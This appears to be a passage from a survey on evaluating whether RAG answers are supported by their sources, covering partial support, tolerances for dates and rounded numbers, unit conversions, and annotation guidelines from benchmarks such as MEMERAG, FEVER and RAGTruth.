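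Selection must also be part of the explanation, because a pair could enter GRAYFACTS only if at least one language model had disagreed with the benchmark's label. That made low scores for similar models almost certain. A high score might mean that a judge is as strict as the benchmarks, or only that it differs from the four models used for the search. The researchers included these pairs because they didn't think there was one right answer, so a high score can't show that the judge is right. Even the two best judges on the cleaned set, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on only 69.2% of the ambiguous pairs, compared with 85.3% of the clear ones.

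### Split, fail, keep or discard

Splitting suits a compound sentence because it replaces one vague verdict with two definite ones and shows which part needs correcting. It doesn't help with "outperforms all baselines", which is already a single claim, or with the green jackets, where the missing fact isn't part of the sentence. It can do harm with the plant in Zhangzhou. If the splitter produces "the plant was relocated in 2007", it keeps only one of the two readings, and an annotator who sees only that claim won't know there was another.

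Splitting can also make an answer look easier to verify than it is, because the reader still sees the whole sentence with one citation at the end. *CiteEval* argues that any citation on a partly supported sentence may mislead people into trusting all of it, since citations build credibility and readers don't always check them. Its annotators can add a citation numbered 0 for content that came from the model's own knowledge. If a system displayed this mark, readers could see which sentences contain something the sources lack.

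Counting partial support as no support is simpler, and it suits readers who must not rely on an unsupported detail. It also removes any incentive to attach an invented claim to a well-sourced fact. But it treats a sentence with one harmless addition the same as a complete fabrication, and it penalises systems whose evidence is spread over several passages if annotators read only one. The share of partly supported sentences varies widely. In the TREC study, people who worked without seeing an automatic verdict labelled 25% of sentences partly supported. Of the 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that Zhang and colleagues used, which had nearly the same labels, 11% were partly supported.

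A middle label keeps information that a strict rule discards, and it can help human reviewers find the sentences that need their attention. But people and automatic judges often disagree about where partial support begins and ends. GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed on 44% of the same TREC sentences. In about five-sixths of these disagreements, calculated from the figures that Thakur and colleagues report, one of the two had chosen partial support. In the most common disagreement, which accounted for 15% of all sentences, GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support.

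Middle labels also make it harder to test judges that give only two verdicts. Ding and colleagues offer two ways to score such judges on VeriGray. One leaves out the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. The other ranks the labels from Contradicting up to Explicitly-Supported, takes every pair of sentences with different labels, and counts how often the judge puts them in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error. A judge with two verdicts can't avoid ties, so even one that perfectly separated the supported sentences from all the others would have an error of roughly 17%, given the overall shares of the labels in VeriGray.

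Discarding ambiguous items makes sense when comparing judges, because a test question without a right answer can't show which judge is better. It is a poor way to measure a RAG system, because readers still have to deal with the ambiguous sentences. Suppose one system writes 80 supported sentences and 20 unsupported ones, for a score of 80%. Another writes 60 supported sentences, 10 unsupported ones and 30 ambiguous ones. If the evaluator discards those 30, the second system scores 60 out of 70, or 86%, and comes out ahead because so many of its sentences were unclear.

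None of the four treatments suits every case, but if annotators record why each verdict was partial, an evaluator can choose a treatment for each cause. The evaluator should first combine the cited passages and split compound sentences, which removes partial verdicts that come only from the procedure. Overstated claims can then count as unsupported, because the source doesn't back what the answer states. Claims that need a linking fact are worth labeling separately, with the fact written beside them, so that a specialist and a general reader can each decide whether to accept it. For a sentence with two readings, the annotator can record both verdicts, and the evaluator can report the system's score twice, counting these sentences first as supported and then as unsupported.

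## How should a loosely matching time range or quantity be judged?

Shomee and colleagues, whose SCORE framework measures how an answer depends on each piece of evidence, also checked whether an answer's specific details matched the retrieved passages. One example asks about the effects of an ice storm on coastal protection and buildings in Richland, South Carolina. The answer states that climate change could worsen such problems "over the next 30 to 50 years", but none of the retrieved passages gives that range. The human annotators marked the timeline "yes", meaning the passages supported it. GPT-4o marked it "N/A" because the wording was vague, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, marked it "no" because the range wasn't verifiable.

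The range came from the prompt. Shomee and colleagues attached an invented user profile to every question, and this one described a wastewater treatment specialist with the timeline "30 - 50 years". The prompt also told the model to work the user's timeline into its recommendations, and the model made this planning period part of a forecast. As in the earlier Freedonia example, an evaluator has to decide whether the user's own text counts as a source. But this claim is unsupported either way, because the profile shows only that the specialist is planning 30 to 50 years ahead, which isn't evidence about future ice storms.

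A literal reading of the written guideline gives "no". Under it, annotators were to choose "yes" if at least one passage supported the timeline, "no" if the answer mentioned a timeline that no passage supported, and "N/A" only if the answer mentioned no timeline. The instructions for the automatic judges made the same distinctions and added that an unverified detail must get "no" rather than "N/A". Only Qwen followed the rule. Shomee and colleagues explain that the annotators chose "yes" because the answer mentioned a timeline, whereas the guideline required a passage to support it.

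Pairs of annotators checked four kinds of detail in 50 answers and agreed much less often about time than about the other three.

| Detail | Agreement between annotators | Kappa | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |
| Timeline | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |

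Raw agreement of 52% and a kappa of 0.26 imply chance agreement of about 35%, close to the 33% expected from people who use three labels equally often. "N/A" was therefore a common choice, and some disagreements were probably about whether an answer mentioned a timeline at all.

The guideline counted a location as supported if the state matched, so a passage about Charleston could support the location in an answer about Richland. It had no similar rule for time to help an annotator compare "the next 30 to 50 years" with a passage about 2100.

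The study can't show that the rule for location caused the higher agreement. Place names are usually more definite than phrases such as "in the coming decades", so people might have agreed more about location without any rule. Annotators agreed about as well on hazards as on location, even though hazards, like timelines, had no tolerance rule. A tolerance rule also couldn't have settled whether the Richland answer deserved "N/A". A proper test would have annotators label the same timelines with and without a rule.

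### Events, states and amounts

A tolerance rule sets how large a mismatch an annotator should forgive. Before applying one, the annotator has to compare the descriptions of the period in the source and the claim to see whether there is a mismatch.

Suppose the source places an event within a period $S$, and the claim places it within a period $C$. The source supports the claim if $S$ lies entirely inside $C$ ($S \subseteq C$). For example, a passage that dates the opening of the Forth Bridge to 4 March 1890 supports the claim that it opened in the 1890s, but a passage that gives only the 1890s doesn't support the claim that it opened in 1890.

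The direction reverses for a state that lasts throughout a period, so the source supports the claim when $C \subseteq S$. If a factory was open continuously from 1950 to 1980, it was open throughout the 1960s. The same rule applies to the absence of an event. If no train crossed the bridge before 1890, none crossed it in 1885.

Amounts that build up over time follow neither rule. One abstract retrieved for the Richland question is about Iqaluit, in northern Canada, and uses a scenario in which relative sea level rises by 0.7 metres between 2010 and 2100. It doesn't support the claim that the sea will rise by 0.7 metres by 2060, although 2060 falls within the period. A steady rise would give about 0.39 metres by then, but the abstract doesn't specify a steady rise. It also describes the figure as "near upper-limit", so an answer that presents it as the expected rise overstates the source even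 if it keeps the year 2100.

A long-term average also doesn't support a claim about a shorter period. According to the same abstract, the ice-free season has lengthened by 1.0 to 1.5 days per year since 1979, but it could still have been shorter in one year than in the year before.

| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | It opened in the 1890s. | Supported |
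| The bridge opened in the 1890s. | It opened in 1890. | Not supported |
| The reservoir will be full by 2055. | It will be full by 2075. | Supported, if "full by" means that it first fills by then |
| The strike took place between 1880 and 1890. | It took place between 1885 and 1895. | Not supported, because it may have happened before 1885 |
| The factory was open throughout 1950–1980. | It was open throughout the 1960s. | Supported |
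| The factory was open throughout the 1960s. | It was open throughout 1950–1980. | Not supported |
| Sea level will rise by 0.7 metres between 2010 and 2100. | It will rise by 0.7 metres by 2060. | Not supported |
| The ice-free season has lengthened by at least a day per year on average since 1979. | It was longer in 2005 than in 2004. | Not supported |

Everyday wording often leaves the type of statement unclear. "The town flooded in the 1960s" normally describes one or more events, while "the town prospered in the 1960s" suggests a state that lasted for most of the decade. The Richland answer could mean that ice storms will keep getting worse throughout the period, or that they will have become worse at some point within it. A forecast for 2060 alone could support the second reading but not the first.

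"The next 30 to 50 years" also has an uncertain end. Counting from 2026, the period starts that year and ends somewhere between 2056 and 2076, whereas "in 30 to 50 years" would place the whole event between those two later dates.

Research on the order of events suggests that people find endings particularly hard to judge. In *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, Ning, Wu and Roth (2018) asked online workers to compare events in news articles. The workers' answers were correct 67% of the time when they compared starting times but 37% of the time when they compared ending times, which also took them longer (an average of 52 seconds per answer instead of 33). The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about how long events last.

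Ning and colleagues proposed comparing the start and end points of two periods separately, so that annotators who agree about the start but not the end don't have to label the whole relation vague. They then simplified the task by comparing only start times and separating actual events from intentions, opinions and hypotheses. Experts in a pilot reached a kappa of 0.84, compared with the 0.60s in earlier work, but the pilot tested both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated. An evaluator checking a source can't ignore end times, since a deadline may be the most important part of a claim. But recording separate verdicts for the start and end would at least show where annotators disagree.

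### Relative dates and dates of the wrong precision

In an article from 2023, "last year" means 2022, so the article supports an answer that gives 2022. If a model copies "last year" into an answer in 2026, readers will wrongly take it to mean 2025. This error is easier to miss with long forecasts. In a source from 2010, "the next 50 years" ends in 2060, but an answer that repeats the phrase in 2026 moves the end to 2076.

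Annotators therefore need the source's date, and the protocol should specify what to do if it is missing. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns hospital discharge summaries into timelines by anchoring relative dates to each patient's dates of birth, admission and discharge. For a patient admitted on 6 January 2010, "5 days before admission" becomes 1 January 2010, and "Quit smoking 7 years ago" becomes 2003, without a month or day. Even the year may be too precise, because someone who says this in early January could well have quit in the autumn of 2002.

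The system's prompt includes the rule that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one", and the scoring rubric has separate codes for dates that are wrong, too coarse, or too precise, and for ranges with a wrong endpoint. But the numerical score doesn't follow this rule. If the type of date is labeled correctly, a date in the wrong year gets half credit, the same as a correct date that lacks the day.

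The clinical timelines also show that these errors are hard to tell apart. Across 15,891 events, human reviewers found 608 timing errors and an automatic judge found 602, but they were often different errors. The judge reported 200 that the reviewers did not, and 136 of these were ranges it marked as wrong or dates it marked as too coarse. It also missed 169 of the 175 cases in which the system attached an overly specific date or time label to background facts, such as medication a patient was already taking.

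If the source gives 4 March 1890, it fully supports "1890", contradicts "1891", and only partly supports "4 March 1890 at noon", because it doesn't give the hour. A coarse date is still a fault in a clinical timeline, which should preserve as much detail as the record contains. An evaluator who cares about missing detail should measure specificity separately instead of calling the coarse date unsupported.

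The same asymmetry applies to details other than dates. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on fictional news so that they can't answer from memory. In one story, a journalist doubts whether a certification programme can address "systemic issues". A question asks what she doubted about its ability to address exploitative labour practices. These are one kind of systemic issue, but the article doesn't say she had them in mind, so the correct response is that the question can't be answered. Glockner and colleagues found that models had trouble detecting such subtle mismatches.

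### Rounded and hedged numbers

If a document gives 1000.3 and an answer gives 1000, most readers would probably not call the answer wrong. Seo and colleagues use this as their model case of numerical ambiguity, provided that the context doesn't seem to require an exact figure. The document contradicts the answer if "1000" means exactly 1000, but supports it if "1000" is rounded to the nearest whole number, which covers everything from 999.5 up to 1000.5.

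Linguists disagree about how people understand round numbers. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts with a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres, which looks absurdly precise, while "100 metres" would look normal. Krifka explains the difference by what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who meant "roughly 38" would have said "forty", which is shorter, so a listener who hears "thirty-eight" infers that the speaker means exactly 38. "Forty" can be exact or approximate, but the listener takes it as approximate unless the context demands precision, because the approximate meaning covers more values and is therefore more likely to be true.

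Which numbers count as round depends on the unit. In Krifka's examples, "twenty-four hours" and "twelve months" are approximate, while "twenty-three hours" and "eleven months" are precise, because a day and a year are natural units of time. An answer that changes "eleven months" to "a year" may therefore lose more precision than one that changes "twelve months" to "a year".

Peter Lasersohn's account is closer to the strict view. He describes a "pragmatic halo" of values around an expression that are close enough for the purpose at hand. For him, "she arrived at three o'clock" is literally false if she arrived at one minute past three, but people accept it. Ding and colleagues' standard counts what people ordinarily mean by an expression as part of the document. Under that standard, rounding looks like part of entailment if Krifka is right, but more like a tolerance added to it if Lasersohn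 is right.

Recent experiments favour the view that people take bare numbers to be exact. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) first asked 420 people whether a statement was a reasonable description of a fact. People more readily accepted a round number that was off by three, such as "30 marbles" for 33, than a non-round number that was off by three, such as "32 marbles" for 35, so they knew that speakers round.

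A second experiment closely resembled the "according to" test for attribution. John says there are 30 marbles in a bowl, and participants decide whether it is right that "according to what John said, there are 27–33 marbles". Only 10% accepted such ranges, and the results were similar for round and non-round numbers. When John said "about 30", 86% accepted the range.

If there are exactly 30 marbles, the number lies between 27 and 33, so John's statement entails the range. People rejected the range anyway, probably because it suggests that John was unsure. An annotator can therefore reject a claim for misrepresenting how precise the source was, even when the claim follows from the source. A protocol has to specify whether a claim only needs to follow from the source or must also reflect its precision.

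Some participants made the opposite mistake. After hearing "about 30", 31% accepted that there were 30 marbles according to the speaker. A further version replaced the range with "close to 30" and dropped the training examples. In that version, 68% made this mistake, and the share who accepted the approximate wording after hearing a bare number rose from 10% to 37%. Katzir and Ariel can't say which of the two changes was responsible. But either rate, 31% or 68%, suggests that many annotators won't notice when an answer drops "about", which makes the claim stronger than its source.

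Ranges appear to cause trouble for automatic checkers too. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compared eight models, and all of them scored lower, by 0.6 to 7.1 points, when the numbers in the original claims were replaced with ranges. Approximate numbers changed the scores less in every model with a reported result.

"More than" sets only a lower limit. The passage about the Forth Bridge reports that construction employed more than 4,000 men, which supports "more than 3,000" but not "more than 5,000". Strictly, it doesn't support "about 4,000" either, because the number could be much higher, though few writers would describe 9,000 men as "more than 4,000".

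| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The road is 1000.3 metres long. | It is 1000 metres long. | Supported if the protocol allows rounding |
| The road is 1000 metres long. | It is 1000.3 metres long. | Not supported, because the claim adds precision |
| The bowl holds 33 marbles. | It holds about 30 marbles. | Depends on the tolerance for "about" |
| The bowl holds about 30 marbles. | It holds exactly 30 marbles. | Not supported |
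| More than 4,000 men worked on the bridge. | More than 3,000 men worked on it. | Supported |
| More than 4,000 men worked on the bridge. | More than 5,000 men worked on it. | Not supported |
| The accident injured 25 people. | It injured between 20 and 30 people. | Supported by logic, though some readers will object |
| The accident injured between 20 and 30 people. | It injured 25 people. | Not supported |

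### Units and calculations

A number in an answer can match one in the source even when the claims differ. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits the figures in answers from financial AI systems, therefore gives separate verdicts on the value, on what the number refers to, and on whether the cited source supports both. An answer of "$0.54 million" passes the first check against a filing's figure of 542 because the digits agree after rounding. But the filing gives the amount in plain dollars, so the answer is about a thousand times too large and fails the second check. In another case, an answer copied a holding of 256 shares correctly but attributed it to a whole investment group instead of one of its members.

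The prompt in *KAHAN* (2025), a system that writes financial reports, is much more permissive about what a number refers to. It accepts "the closing price is $100.5" if this fits any commodity in the data. Brent crude closed at $100.54, so the statement passes, although the other two commodities closed at $7.71 and $94.42. The rounding is harmless, but a reader who thinks the sentence is about natural gas will be badly misled.

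Converting units can also add precision that the source doesn't support. If a source says that a town is 5 miles away, "8 kilometres" is a fair conversion, but "8.047 kilometres" is too precise. The same applies to calculations with rounded numbers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests the claims in research papers, discusses a reported gain of 21.8 points, calculated as $79.1 - 57.3$. Each score could be off by up to 0.05 because of rounding, so the true gain lies between 21.7 and 21.9, but "21.8", stated to one decimal place, covers only 21.75 to 21.85. The printed scores are consistent with the claim but don't prove it, and the test left seven such claims undecided. In an ordinary RAG answer, "about 22 points" would avoid the problem.

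Ranges built from two sources need similar care. Suppose one passage predicts that a reservoir will fill within 30 years, and another predicts 50. An answer can correctly say that estimates range from 30 to 50 years. But if it says the reservoir will fill in 30 to 50 years, it presents two conflicting forecasts as one, and the first passage contradicts it. Claims about a continuing state are easier to combine. If one passage shows that a factory was open throughout the 1950s and another that it was open throughout the 1960s, together they support the claim that it was open for both decades.

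### Strict, lenient and purpose-dependent rules

The strict view is that a number in the answer should match the source unless there is a written exception. *RAGShield* (2026), a method for detecting altered figures in government documents, argues that a statement such as "the standard deduction is $15,000" is simply correct or incorrect, with "no ambiguity, no interpretation, no context-dependence". This goes too far, since the US standard deduction depends on the tax year and filing status. But strictness has practical benefits. A RAG system is given the source figure, so even a small discrepancy suggests that it miscopied the figure or took it from elsewhere. An exact rule also spares annotators from guessing how much error is acceptable.

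*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, applies such a rule. It ignores trailing zeros, so 25.7600 matches 25.76, but it rejects 0.12 for 0.125 unless the reference answer includes a tolerance. This avoids disputes about whether 0.125 should round to 0.12 or 0.13. As a test of support, however, the rule treats harmless rounding and serious errors alike.

The case for leniency is that people ordinarily round numbers to make them easier to read and remember, and a reader who sees a gain of 5 points instead of 4.8 usually loses nothing. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its checker to accept approximate matches and gives this same example. It sets no limit, so the checker has to decide whether 4.6 or 4.4 would also be close enough. For dates, a generous reading of "about" can cover several years. *NumPert* (2025), which tests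 how models handle altered numbers, approximates dates by rounding them to the nearest decade.

Some protocols try to set a limit based on how the numbers are written. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of search systems, allows rounding only if the two numbers have different numbers of digits. It accepts 100.1 as a match for 100, but not 110. It also rejects 1,880 for 1,882, although this is normal rounding to the nearest ten. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a method for verifying figures as a model writes them, has separate policies for exact matches, rounding to a stated precision and changes of scale, such as "1.5 thousand" for 1,500. It allows a wider tolerance only if the answer contains a qualifier such as "about". This is the best of these rules for judging support, because it gives more latitude only when the reader can tell that the number is approximate.

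The third view is that the acceptable error depends on what the number is for. Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, notes that "100 people attended" can count as true if 98 or 102 people came. But in Krifka's example of a car for sale at one thousand euros, the buyer can't offer less on the grounds that the number is round. A dose, a legal deadline and a crowd estimate should have different tolerances.

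*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this view to a test of what models know without retrieval. It replaces a general instruction about significant figures with an accepted range for each numerical answer. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities must match, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above roughly 10,000 by about 5%. The allowed error jumps oddly at the thresholds, for example from about 100 for an answer of 10,000 to about 500 for an answer of 10,001.

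A tolerance designed for models answering from memory can also be wrong for RAG. One of their questions asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. A model answered that the exact number was 2,111,532, and the new rule accepts this. That is impressively close for an answer from memory. But if a retrieved passage had given the right figure, the same answer would be a copying error, made worse by the claim that the number was exact.

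Conversely, a source can support an answer that this test doesn't accept. When the reference answer is 120,000 citations, Haas and colleagues treat "more than 50k" as not attempting the question, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. But a passage that gives 120,000 entails that there are more than 50,000, so the answer is faithful even though it doesn't provide what the user asked for.

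A percentage tolerance also works poorly for some quantities. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) converts answers to common units and then accepts errors of up to 5%. That is reasonable for a length or a mass, whose scale starts at zero. For temperature, the result depends on the unit. An answer of 30°C is 50% higher than a correct value of 20°C, but in kelvins the same error is 3.4%. The tolerance is even less suitable for calendar years, since 5% of 1890 is almost 95 years. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) avoids this by requiring years and whole-number counts to be exact and allowing a small tolerance only for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals.

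Even a carefully chosen tolerance lets some errors pass. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, found no official tolerance for grading such answers and derived its own. Its designers estimated how much rounding could change the answers and chose the tightest of five standard tolerances that would allow for that change. For most types of problem, this was 1%. They then introduced 97 known kinds of mistake to see which ones the grading would catch. In one kind of radiotherapy calibration, it never caught the omission of either of two correction factors, because leaving out either one changed the answer too little. If the omission itself matters, an evaluator has to check the working as well as the final number.

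The timeline in the Richland answer is unsupported under all three views, so the annotators' "yes" can't be defended as a generous tolerance. It fails a strict rule because no passage contains it. A lenient rule allows some difference between the answer's number and the source's, but the retrieved evidence has no forecast of ice storms for a similar period to compare with. The scenario for 2100 is about sea level in Iqaluit, so even a tolerance of several decades wouldn't make it relevant. Under a purpose-dependent rule, the phrase might be acceptable if it only reminded the specialist of the planning period. But the answer uses it to say when climate change could make matters worse, and someone planning a treatment plant could take that as a research finding.

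Annotators holding these views would disagree if one passage had forecast worse ice storms in South Carolina by 2080. The longest period in the answer, counted from 2026, ends in 2076, four years earlier. A strict annotator would reject the claim because the change might come between 2076 and 2080. A lenient one would accept it because four years is a small difference in a forecast covering half a century. On the third view, the specialist could reasonably rely on the answer when choosing the size of a plant, but not when signing a contract that expires in 2076. A protocol could settle this with a rule as simple as the one for location, such as allowing a difference of up to five years in forecasts more than 20 years ahead. It would also have to tell annotators to name the passage that gives the date before they apply the tolerance.

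## Which annotation rules settle borderline cases, and do they work?

A tolerance rule settles only one kind of borderline case. In *MEMERAG*, a benchmark for testing automatic judges, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) tried to write rules for the whole task of judging support. The questions were in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, and five language models wrote the answers from Wikipedia passages. Native speakers of each language checked every sentence against the answer's five source passages and ignored anything else they knew about the subject.

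### From 0.45 to 0.81

In a first pilot, three annotators marked each sentence of ten English answers as supported or chose from seven kinds of mistake, such as a contradiction, a shift in nuance or an opinion presented as fact. Agreement was very low. Cruz Blandón and colleagues cut the list to three (stating an opinion as fact, drawing a wrong conclusion, and anything else), but agreement was still only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1.

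After studying the disagreements, they made four changes. They added the label "challenging to determine". They split each verdict into a coarse label (supported, not supported or challenging to determine) and a finer label that gives the reason. They drew a flow chart so that all annotators would reason the same way. They replaced the names of the finer labels with numbers, because annotators could misinterpret the names. Agreement on the coarse labels rose to 0.81.

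Some of the rise in agreement from 0.45 to 0.81 probably came from counting fewer distinctions. Two annotators who both choose "not supported" for different reasons agree at the coarse level, but they may be counted as disagreeing in the 0.45 figure. Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences, and they both accept 60, both reject 30 and split on the other 10. If they give different reasons for 15 of the 30 rejected sentences, they agree on 90% of the coarse verdicts but only 75% of the finer ones. In the finished benchmark, agreement on the finer labels in English was 0.63 in a small sample and 0.41 in a larger one, which isn't clearly better than in the pilot. That comparison is a little unfair, because the finer labels also divide supported sentences into paraphrases and logical conclusions.

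Cruz Blandón and colleagues introduced the four changes together, after further rounds of practice, so their separate effects are unknown. The "challenging" label probably contributed little directly, since annotators applied it to between 0.2% (French) and 3.2% (English) of sentences. The flow chart seems more likely to have helped, but its fixed order of questions should help most with choosing a reason, and agreement on reasons stayed low.

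A language model also helped the annotators by highlighting sentences in the passages that might support the answer. This saves time and draws annotators' attention to the same evidence. But it can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, if everyone reads the highlighted sentence and misses a qualification further down.

### Eight grounds for "not supported"

Cruz Blandón and colleagues also turned their guidelines into a prompt for automatic judges. It instructs the judge to reject a sentence if any of these eight statements is true:

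1. It contains information that the passages neither state nor directly imply.
2. It contradicts the passages.
3. It introduces new information.
4. It misrepresents the passages or paraphrases them inaccurately.
5. It draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.
6. It changes their level of certainty, specificity or nuance.
7. It doesn't address the specific aspect that the question asked about.
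8. It confuses or misrepresents separate facts when it summarises several passages.

The rule about certainty and specificity is the most useful for borderline cases. It rejects "construction began in late 1882" when the passage gives only 1882, and "the drug will help" when the passage has "may help". But it doesn't distinguish claims that are more specific or certain than the passage from claims that are less so. Read literally, it also rejects "the bridge opened in 1890" when the passage gives 4 March 1890, although the passage entails the claim.

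The rule about addressing the question doesn't belong in a test of support. The benchmark has a separate label for relevance, and the prompt doesn't include the question, so a judge would have to guess it. Rashkin and colleagues, who devised the "according to" test, tell their annotators to ignore relevance when judging support. That is the better rule, because an answer can report its source accurately without addressing the question.

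Two of the grounds for rejecting a sentence, unsupported information and new information, are almost the same. This does no harm if judges only accept or reject sentences, but judges who must also give a reason could easily choose different grounds for the same sentence.

The prompt also doesn't cover sentences that make no claim. In one *MEMERAG* example, the answer to a German question about well-known universities in Pennsylvania includes the sentence "Hier sind einige Beispiele:" ("Here are some examples:"). It received the labels "not supported" and "contradiction", though it contains nothing that a passage could contradict. VeriGray's decision tree would have set it aside at the start.

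### What the rules left unsettled

To measure agreement, Cruz Blandón and colleagues had three people annotate the answers to ten questions in each language. They also built an extended set, with 150 questions per language and five annotators per sentence. In that set they removed the "challenging to determine" option so that annotators had to decide, even if this caused more disagreement. The table gives Gwet's AC1 for both sets.

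| Language | Verdict, three annotators | Reason, three annotators | Verdict, five annotators | Reason, five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The three-annotator figures come from only 104 sentences, 13 of them in English, so the extended set of 1,352 sentences is a better guide. Agreement on the verdict in that set is still fairly high, at 0.72 to 0.91. It dropped most in French, where annotators had hardly ever used the "challenging" label, so removing that label can't explain much of the drop. The main reason may be the small size of the first French sample (23 sentences).

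Agreement on reasons stayed low in both sets. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the guidelines. They suspect some of it cannot be removed, because it remained after so much work on the rules.

Low agreement also makes it risky to compare languages by the reasons annotators chose. Annotators chose "wrong reasoning" for 10% of the English sentences but for less than 2% in every other language. They called 41% of the English sentences logical conclusions from the passages, compared with 6% of the Hindi ones. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute such differences to the questions and the models' accuracy. But each language had its own annotators, so the differences may partly reflect how each group used the labels.

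The rules also don't cover questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president of Spain?" Passages from different years can give different answers, and the questions rarely include a date. Cruz Blandón and colleagues used a language model to find such questions and removed 527 of 9,782, or about 5%. Removing them is reasonable for a benchmark, but users of a real system will still ask them. Annotators could judge many of these answers if the protocol included the dates of the question and each passage.

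### How other projects handle the same points

Two other large datasets have detailed written rules. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators checked 185,445 short claims against the introductions of Wikipedia articles and labeled each one supported, refuted or "not enough info". In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text in nearly 18,000 responses, including answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. The table compares the rules for these two datasets with those of Rashkin and colleagues and MEMERAG.

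| | Rashkin and colleagues | Thorne and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Cruz Blandón and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | Exclude assumptions beyond the text | Exclude it unless a Wikipedia sentence states it | Count it as hallucination, but flag it if it may be true | Exclude it |
| Inference | Accept what clearly follows, including arithmetic | Accept common-sense reasoning | Reject plausible details and common norms | Accept direct inference |
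| Paraphrase | Reject misleading wording and slight changes of detail | Accept synonyms and harmless changes of tense | Reject wording that changes the implication | Reject changes of certainty, specificity or nuance |
| Missing context | Reject answers that omit important context | Flag vague or ambiguous claims | Treat a blank data field as unknown | Offer "challenging to determine" |
| Several passages | Read them together | Combine sentences and select each one used | Read all the supplied passages | Read five together, without confusing separate facts |

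All four groups exclude outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues consider it the main cause of ambiguity in existing benchmarks because its limits are so unclear. Thorne and colleagues let annotators use an outside fact if they can find it on Wikipedia and add the sentence to the evidence, so anyone can check the text behind the verdict. For example, the article on Colin Firth gives his birthday as 10 September. To refute the claim that he is a Gemini, an annotator adds a sentence from the article on Gemini that gives the sign's dates as 21 May to 21 June.

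Niu and colleagues instead count details the source doesn't mention as hallucinations, even if they may be true, because models often get such details wrong. But they flag the ones that may be true, which make up 13% of all marked spans and 29% of those in answers to questions. An evaluator who doesn't mind true additions can leave the flagged spans out of the count.

Inference is harder to regulate. Thorne and colleagues ask annotators to use common sense but not world knowledge, and one of their examples shows how hard it is to separate the two. The claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and the article calls her a Colombian singer. They recommend "not enough info" because a person can have two citizenships, but an annotator needs world knowledge to think of dual citizenship. Under the general guideline, annotators judge whether the evidence gives a stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the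 claim, and by that standard they could fairly choose "refuted".

*RAGTruth* has a stricter rule. One recipe reads "Stir in onions, cheese, salt, pepper, and bacon", and the model's version has "cooked onions". Niu and colleagues count "cooked" as a subtle addition without a basis, although many cooks would assume it. Yet their prompt for automatic detectors accepts information "inferred from" the passages. The two instructions are compatible only if "inferred" means that a conclusion must follow from the passages, not just be likely, and the prompt doesn't define the word.

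Rashkin and colleagues judge paraphrases with a test borrowed from journalism. A paraphrase passes if the source's author would agree with the interpretation. This catches wording that is literally accurate but misleading. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, gives the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence shows that she has only ever run unopposed. The evidence entails the claim, but the source's author would probably object to the impression the claim gives. *AVeriTeC* puts such claims in the same category as claims with conflicting evidence.

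In another of Niu and colleagues' examples, the annotators marked a paraphrase as an evident conflict even though every word in it comes from the passage. The passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures and adds that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which gives the range for good pictures as the range for the best ones.

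A rule about missing information can change how two models compare. In *RAGTruth*, models wrote business descriptions from a table in which some fields were blank, and they often took a blank to mean "no". Niu and colleagues decided that a blank means "unknown" and flagged every such error. Under their rule, GPT-4's descriptions had 354 flagged stretches of text and GPT-3.5's had 384, so the two models look about equally unreliable. Without the errors over blank fields, the counts fall to 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5. Both sets of counts are valid, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could misjudge the models.

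Thorne and colleagues avoided many vague claims. Claim writers had to avoid hedges such as "might be", and annotators could flag words such as "many" and "several". About 7% of the claims were too vague or ambiguous to keep. An evaluator of a RAG system can't exclude vague claims in this way.

It is hard to tell how well these rules work because none of the four groups had people label the same claims with and without the final rules. Thorne and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 among five annotators on 7,506 claims. Rashkin and colleagues report 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement. In *RAGTruth*, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of the marked stretches of text. The tasks and statistics differ too much to rank these results.

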